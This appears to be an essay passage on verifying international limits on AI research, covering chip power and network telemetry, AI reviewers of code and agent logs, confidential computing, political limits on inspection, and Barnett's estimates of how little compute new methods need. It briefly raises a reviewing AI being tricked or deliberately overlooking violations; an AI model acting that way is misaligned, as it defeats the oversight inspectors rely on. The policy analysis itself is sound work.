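Inspectors can learn something about a data center's work without reading any code, because different jobs use different amounts of power and send different amounts of data between chips. A program can learn to recognize these patterns. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests giving inspectors temporary access to the code so they can label real jobs and train such a program on reliable examples. The inspectors might have to live on site for a while, with restricted communication to their home country, to keep them from leaking secrets.

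These measurements could help confirm the size of a training run, but they would help much less with the rest of the specimen clause. Even distinguishing training from inference would do little to show whether a developer had broken the clause, because developers may increasingly use inference to generate training data, as *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) points out. Agents writing 100,000 training tasks would produce much the same measurements as agents answering customers. Alignment research and capability research could also use the same chips in the same way.

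Telling such jobs apart requires reading them. Scher proposes having AI systems review code, experiment logs and requests to agents, and report only possible violations to inspectors. Under the specimen clause, the reviewing system might report that a project had no human question on record, without revealing the project's subject. AI companies already screen requests for forbidden uses, so adding AI research to the list would be fairly easy. Proving to a foreign inspector that the screening covers every chip would be much harder. The inspector would also need to know that nobody had tricked the reviewing system and that it wasn't deliberately overlooking violations.

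*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) proposes special hardware for checking data centers, together with a separate data center that both sides have verified. Computers there could analyze confidential records without revealing them to either government. Much of this technology still needs development, so a treaty signed soon would have to rely more on auditors and interviews.

Governments may refuse even good monitoring. Daley (2026) argues in *Proving the Negative* that evidence of compliance tends to expose other secrets, such as how quickly a country can gather computing power or which sites do military work. A government that fears spying will hand over less data. Its rival then has more doubts and asks for more access, which increases the fear of spying. Daley proposes designing each check so that the inspected side can see exactly what inspectors collected and kept,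 but doesn't claim this would fully solve the problem.

Agent logs would be an extreme example, because they contain the research itself. A domestic regulator could read them under secrecy rules and punish leaks, but China and the United States would hardly let each other's inspectors read their companies' logs. A treaty based on the specimen clause might therefore leave the autonomy test to each country's own regulator and have foreign inspectors check only the large runs.

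Even then, somebody has to decide how much doubt is acceptable. Daley recalls that in 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to check a ban on all nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Both numbers were political judgments. The treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, the ones that required inspections.

### How small a research project can be

Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, produced the estimate Scher relies on, that about half of 36 methods behind two leading open models took fewer than eight H100s to develop. By Barnett's calculations, all the experiments in the 2017 transformer paper took about 4 × 10^19 operations. A single H100 chip running at 40% of its top speed performs about 4 × 10^14 operations a second, so it could repeat them in

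(4 × 10^19) / (4 × 10^14) = 10^5 seconds,

or about 28 hours. An inspector would have almost no chance of noticing that from outside.

Nine of the 36 methods took a negligible number of operations. Most were ways of doing the same mathematics more efficiently, which researchers can check without training a whole model. Some still needed many chips for a short time. One method for spreading a model across chips used hardware equivalent to about 50 H100s.

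Barnett's figures leave out unpublished failed experiments and later tests on larger models. Failures matter more for agents, which may try hundreds of ideas to find a few that work. The study also covers only the main stage of training. Researchers facing a compute limit would probably find ways to use less.

A secret group could therefore break paragraph 1 of the specimen clause without leaving any evidence outside its building. Scher considers secret data centers the hardest problem in verifying research limits, because agents could both think up ideas and test them there.

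Detection could get easier if research keeps requiring more computing power. Barnett found that the computing power of the hardware used to develop new methods had roughly doubled each year. If that continued, the typical new method in 2028 would need about 1,000 H100s, which are much harder to hide than eight.
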